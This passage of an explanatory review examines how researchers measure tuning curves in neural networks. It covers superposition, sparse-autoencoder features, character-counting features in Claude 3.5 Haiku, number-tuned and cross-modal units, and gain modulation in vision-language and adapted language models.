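Unit 1 responds equally to dogs, wheels and rain, so it has no sensible label. A later unit can still detect dogs by adding units 1 and 2 and subtracting a threshold:

$$\text{dog}=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1)$$

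This gives 1 for a dog and 0 for each of the other five features. The other features have similar readouts, so the network loses no information as long as only one feature is present at a time.

But if a wheel and a 7 appear together, all four units have an activity of 1 and all six readouts indicate that their feature is present. Superposition therefore works best for rare features. If each of the six appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about one input in 700.

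Rotating the axes of a representation can hide features that would otherwise each have their own unit. With superposition, there are more features than units, so no rotation can give every feature its own unit.

Superposition can also produce a false gain field. Suppose a unit responds 2, 6 and 2 to three counts in English text, and French text adds 4 because the unit also stores a "French" feature. The whole curve moves up to 6, 10 and 6, but an experimenter who compared only the peaks would report that French raises the unit's gain by two-thirds. The experimenter could catch the mistake by testing French text with no count in it.

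### The trouble with top-activating examples

A quick way to label a unit is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate it most. This covers only one end of the tuning curve. Suppose a unit is shown 100 pictures of dogs and 1,000 pictures of wheels, and its average response is 10 for dogs and 6 for wheels. The twenty strongest responses could all be to dogs, although wheels account for 86% of the unit's total activity.

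Bolukbasi and colleagues described the problem in the language model BERT in 2021 and called it an "interpretability illusion". The sentences in one dataset that most activated a unit often had an obvious theme, but those from another dataset could suggest a quite different one. Each dataset contains only a small part of what people might write, so a unit can look simple because the dataset lacks the inputs that would show otherwise.

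Recent work on monkeys uses a stricter version of the method. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used a digital twin of 438 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) and 205 in V4 to screen 1.2 million images. A language model then described the 15 images that activated each neuron most and the 15 that activated it least. Images generated from the descriptions of the most activating images drove more than 96% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with 10% for random photographs. Images generated from the descriptions of the least activating images pushed 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile, but only 56% of V1 neurons.

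Testing a description on new images improves on just inferring it from the old ones, but it tests only the ends of the tuning curve. It therefore can't show how the response changes in between or whether the neuron also responds to something the description leaves out.

### Tuning of learned directions

Because of superposition, many researchers now measure the tuning of directions in the population's activity. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite the activity $\mathbf{x}$ of a layer as a combination of a few items from a long list:

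$$\mathbf{f}=\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_e\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_e),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}_d\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

A common training objective is

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the second rewards using few features. Each feature $f_i$ has a direction, the corresponding column of $\mathbf{W}_d$, and the list of these directions is called a dictionary. In the example with four units, a good dictionary would have six features. An experimenter could then plot a clean tuning curve for the "dog" feature, even though no unit has one.

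These directions have limits of their own:

- The researcher chooses the number of features and the penalty $\lambda$. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones.
- The copy is never perfect, and the missing part may matter to the network.
- The encoder ends in a threshold. A context that just adds to a feature's input can therefore look like gain, as it can in an ordinary ReLU unit.
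- A dictionary may use separate features for the same concept in images and in text. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a method designed to reduce this "split dictionary effect". Without such a correction, a feature that responds to only one modality may reflect the dictionary more than the model.

A network also may not have clean features to find. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) argues that a model controlling a robot can succeed at a task without a general understanding of it, so researchers should not assume that the model's features will be perfectly separated. The paper therefore scores each feature against events in the robot's behaviour, which it identifies without using the features.

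### Position in a line of text

The most complete tuning study of a language model so far is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku detects when a line of text is full. Much text on the internet has lines of fixed width, and a model needs this ability to predict such text. The model's input is a series of token IDs, which don't include the number of characters in each token, so it has to learn to count characters.

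In one example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged the activity of every feature in a ten-million-feature dictionary at each position in the line. Ten features had smooth tuning curves that varied greatly across positions. Each responded over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlapped and became wider further along the line. The researchers compare these features to place cells and to the widening number tuning that physiologists find in animals.

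As position changes, the model's average activity traces a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. A linear readout still predicted position very well ($R^2=0.985$), so its success alone would have wrongly suggested that the model stores position as a single quantity that grows along a line. Features from dictionaries of different sizes had very similar tuning, so the ten ranges were not just a result of choosing one dictionary.

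**Two frames in a line.** The second signal here is the width of the line, and it is unusually similar to posture because it combines with position by simple arithmetic:

characters remaining = line width − characters so far

A feature can represent position in either of two reference frames, counting from the start of the line or back from its end. A feature tuned to the eighth character before the end prefers position 42 when the line width is 50 characters and position 72 when it is 80. Dividing the 30-character shift in preferred position by the 30-character change in width gives an index of 1. A feature tuned only to the number of characters so far has an index of 0 because its preferred position stays the same when the width changes.

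The model has both kinds of feature, and Gurnee and colleagues found the attention heads that convert between them. An attention head takes a vector from the current token, the query, and one from an earlier token, the key, and multiplies them item by item to get a score. The head's weights rotate the curve for position so that each position lines up with a slightly larger line width. A simplified version with a single circle shows how this works. If position $i$ and width $k$ are both angles on a circle, and the head adds an offset of $\varepsilon$ characters, the score is

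$$\cos\omega(k-\varepsilon)\cos\omega i+\sin\omega(k-\varepsilon)\sin\omega i=\cos\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)$$

With $\varepsilon=8$, the score peaks when eight characters remain, whatever the width. The same identity turned two gain-modulated units into a head-centred one. However, an attention head multiplies its two signals, whereas a sigmoid unit only adds them.

One head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so the model uses several heads with different offsets, whose combined output differs between the two cases.

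To test this account, the researchers removed the six-dimensional space from one early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other positions, changing only those six dimensions. This was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

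They also predicted an error that the tuning curves measured on prose did not reveal. Some heads that help to count normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they attend to the marker "@@". Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and most of those with a strong effect were related to code.

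Three features in the study respond at the same positions, about 20 to 45 characters into the line, but depend differently on its width. One responds at every width, one responds more strongly on long lines, and one responds more strongly near the end. The second looks like a unit with a gain field, because it responds over a fixed range of positions and its response grows with line width. Gurnee and colleagues describe the three as feature splitting, meaning that the dictionary has divided one feature into several. Deciding between these descriptions would require each feature's full matrix of responses to position and width, and a test of whether the underlying activity is a product of a position term and a width term.

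The study also shows that top-activating examples can miss differences between features. The researchers first saw dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only by testing them on artificially wrapped text. In T-Tech's follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, automatic labels for such features often missed their role in counting, although the features had clear hill-shaped tuning curves.

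### Numbers as digits and words

The way researchers look for number-tuned units can affect whether the units they find respond most to a particular number or just respond more as the number increases. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured tuning to number in 17 language models from five families. The best unit in each model predicted number on new examples with correlations from 0.68 to 0.98.

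When Wu and colleagues ranked units by their linear correlation with number, they found only units whose response steadily rose or fell. This follows from the criterion, since a unit that responds 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 to the numbers 1 to 5 is sharply tuned to 3 but has zero correlation with number. With a criterion that also allowed curved responses, hundreds to thousands of units with bell-shaped responses appeared in every model. These units were common among the 30 best in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but rare or absent among the 30 best in Qwen.

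A "17" unit might respond only to the characters 1 and 7, so the researchers measured each tuning curve twice, once with digits and once with words such as "seventeen". For bell-shaped units in Llama, Phi and Mistral, the correlation between the two curves was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random units. The tuning of bell-shaped units is therefore partly independent of format. Because correlation ignores response size, this test can detect a change in the shape of the tuning between formats but not a change in gain.

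Small networks can show the same mixture of curves. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026), three representative units of a robot's network peaked at 2, 5 and 8. But the responses of 28.1% of units rose with number, and those of 27.3% fell. More units responded most strongly to 1 or 10 than to any number in between. This resembles recordings from animals, but a unit whose response only rises or falls will always respond most strongly at one end of the range.

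Wu and colleagues tried to induce a concept by holding the activation of its most selective unit at a high level. This made the model's text worse without introducing the concept. Adding a direction across the whole population did introduce it. For example, a "Paris" direction turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower. The single units were also less selective than they had first appeared. In one representative model, the difference between a unit's responses to its concept and to other text was about six standard deviations in the examples used to choose the unit, but only about two in new examples.

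The size of the push also matters. The same nominal strength shifted the activity by 12% to 27% of its total size in different Qwen3 models, so their responses were not comparable. Larger models seemed easier to steer under the original procedure, but the trend was not significant after the researchers corrected for the size of the activity and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts.

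A single unit can still have a large effect on a narrow choice. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) asked models to name a number from 1 to 40, where every answer is acceptable. Silencing one selected unit raised the share of "17" replies from 2% to 77% in Qwen3-4B and from 15% to 95% in Qwen3-8B, on prompt wordings not used to select the unit. Silencing any one of 100 comparable random units raised the share by at most 0.3 percentage points. The unit evidently helps keep the model from choosing 17, but showing that it is tuned to 17 would also require a tuning curve.

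### Units that respond to two modalities

A growing number of studies use modality as the second signal. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) divided a vision-language model's units into three types. Visual units responded mainly to image tokens, text units mainly to text tokens, and multimodal units to both. One multimodal unit responded to pictures of doughnuts and to words about them, and in most cases the two modalities indicated the same concept.

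A unit that responds to both modalities is congruent only if it prefers the same concept in each. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured these preferences directly in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. They tested three models on animal sounds, emotions, speakers' gender and spoken languages. For each label, such as "angry", they recorded every unit's average activity for matching audio clips and, separately, for written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry".

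A unit's score for a label is its average activity for that label minus its average for the others. For example, a unit with average activities of 5 for "angry", 2 for "sad", 1 for "disgust", 1 for "fear" and 0 for "happy" has a score of 5 − 1 = 4 for "angry". Lin and colleagues listed the 100 or 200 units with the highest scores in each modality and called the units on both lists cross-modal concept neurons. The lists for matching labels shared significantly more units than those for different labels in all nine cases they could test.

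Comparing entire activity patterns would not have revealed the effect. For emotion, gender and language, whether the audio and text inputs had the same label explained less than 2% of the variation in how similar their patterns were, because most units carry information unrelated to the label.

They then added the difference between two written concepts to the shared units while the model listened to something else:

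$$\tilde h_i=h_i+\lambda\,\big(\mu_i^{\text{text}}(\text{happy})-\mu_i^{\text{text}}(\text{sad})\big)$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{text}}$ is unit $i$'s average activity for the written descriptions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. Across labels, this change made the model report the target more often than the same change to random units did in 18 of 24 cases for Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 of 24 for Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 of 24 for DeSTA2.5-Audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript of the speech, which may have weakened the effect. In the most striking case, Qwen2.5-Omni reported "happy" for every silent clip, up from 20% without the change. Changing the most effective set of random units raised the rate to 45%, so part of the increase did not depend on which units the researchers changed.

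Silencing the shared units harmed the matching task before it harmed other tasks in all eight comparisons for the first two models, and in two of the four comparisons for DeSTA2.5-Audio. Together, the results are good evidence that the first two models use some of the same units to recognise a sound and to understand its description. But the tuning measurements never varied audio and text together, so they cannot show whether one changes the gain of the other. The selection rule also finds only congruent units, so it would miss a unit that preferred "angry" in speech and "happy" in text.

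Lesioning shared units can show what they contribute only if the damage is compared across tasks. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) silenced units that vision-language models shared with text models, and every benchmark score fell to zero. Random lesions of the same size did much less harm. This shows that the shared units are essential, but we can't tell what they contribute because the models failed at every task.

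*Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) deleted 426 features that responded mainly to images and tested how well the model classified images. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 75.0%, but deleting 426 random features reduced it to 75.7%. The features' preference for images was therefore a poor indicator of how much image classification depended on them.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers changed a robot's speed and height by adding directions taken from feed-forward layers. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, readouts recovered how the model linked its instructions to the scene more than 99% of the time. The paper concludes that errors arise later, in the pathway that produces the action, so a clear signal inside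 the model did not guarantee a correct movement. Some robot models also receive the arm's joint angles, so researchers could run the classic gain-field experiment on them with a real posture signal.

### A prompt that strengthens colour or shape

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) reports the closest known counterpart to a gain field in a vision-language model. Song and colleagues asked whether a written prompt changes how a model represents an image. In several models, the image has to come first and tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, so the prompt cannot affect the image tokens. They therefore used two models that allow the text to come first, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL3.

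Their images contained simple objects such as a red heart and a green triangle. To find a direction for "red", they averaged the activity for all red objects and subtracted the average for all objects. They calculated these directions without any prompt, then measured how far each object's activity extended along them under different prompts. They compared two prompts with a baseline prompt that simply described the objects. The prompt to focus on shape strengthened the object's activity along its own shape direction and had much less effect on colour. The prompt to focus on colour did the reverse.

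This resembles gain modulation, since the prompt changes the strength of a preference without replacing it. But a rise along a direction could also come from addition. Suppose activity along the "red" direction is 4 for red objects and −1 for others. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives 6 and −1.5, while adding 2 gives 6 and 1. Both give the same result for red objects, so telling them apart requires measuring the others too. A better test would be to vary the strength of the colour, such as from pale to vivid red.

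The same models also have a signal that does seem to work by addition. When the question in a prompt was about certain objects, the models marked those objects' image tokens with a common direction. A readout could identify these objects after such a prompt but not after an empty or merely descriptive one. Adding the direction to another object made the model treat that object as relevant. In the counting task, for example, the model would answer two when there was one green shape. Adding or subtracting the direction changed about 60% of correct answers in the counting task and nearly all in the two other tasks. Directions learned in one task usually worked in another. Removing the strengthening of colour or shape made the model less confident in its answers, so this effect also contributes to the output.

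### Gain built in by design

In these image models, a gain-like change emerged from training. Two methods published in 2026 instead build gain into the network, and their papers cite the physiology of gain modulation as inspiration. Finding gain in such a network shows only that training used a mechanism the designers built in.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, use gain to adapt a language model to a new subject, such as medicine, without making it forget what it knew. Their method, GAIN, freezes the original weights and learns one multiplier for each element of the signal. In a feed-forward layer, the output becomes

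$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{S}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}\mathbf{h})$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's input, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $\mathbf{S}$ contains the multipliers. The common alternative, LoRA, adds a learned matrix to the weights, which can introduce output patterns that the original layer could not produce.

The researchers trained models on eight subjects in turn, then measured perplexity on text from the earlier subjects (lower perplexity means better prediction). In GPT-2 Large, the version of GAIN that includes feed-forward layers lowered perplexity by 12.9% relative to the original model, while LoRA raised it by 17.9%. In Llama-2-70B, GAIN lowered it by 8.1% and LoRA raised it by 19.5%. However, GAIN adapts less well to each new subject than LoRA. With the same learning rate on medical text, the basic version of GAIN reduced perplexity by 2.0%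 and LoRA by 7.4%.

Yao and colleagues compare their multipliers to gain fields, but the multipliers stay fixed after training, while a gain field changes whenever the eyes move. One can also fold the multipliers into the weights, and then they can no longer be identified as gains. Varying the input of an adapted model would not reveal them, so an experimenter would have to compare the same unit before and after adaptation. The multipliers in GPT-2 Large were also close to 1, ranging from 0.94 to 1.06 under one setting. As with any change of gain, tuning can still shift in later layers.

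In the network of Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, the gain does vary from one input to the next. The network computes a context vector $\mathbf{c}$ from its input $\mathbf{x}$ and uses it to set a gain for every hidden unit:

$$\mathbf{c}=\tanh(\mathbf{C}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_c),\qquad \boldsymbol\gamma=1+0.7\tanh(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{b}_a)$$

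The gains $\boldsymbol\gamma$ lie between 0.3 and 1.7 and multiply each unit's summed input before a threshold. The stimulus determines the gain, so an experimenter can vary the two independently only by overriding the gain. Such gains can move the peak of a unit's tuning curve. If a unit's summed inputs for three stimuli are 4, 5 and 4, and the gains are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the products are 6, 5 and 2, so the preferred stimulus changes from the second to the first.

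Leon tested whether gain and six other mechanisms borrowed from biology would help a network move sooner from memorising its training examples to learning the rule behind them. In one task, the label depended on three of 40 inputs. With all seven mechanisms, the network reached perfect accuracy on new examples after 18 passes through the training data, compared with 137 without them. Removing gain made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came from pruning weak connections and from homeostasis, which adjusts each unit's threshold to keep the unit from being active too often or too rarely.

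In a second task, with noisy labels and every connection active, the network reached perfect accuracy after 2,571 training steps with homeostasis alone and after 2,513 when gain was added. With gain alone, it learned the training set perfectly but never reached 90% accuracy on new examples.
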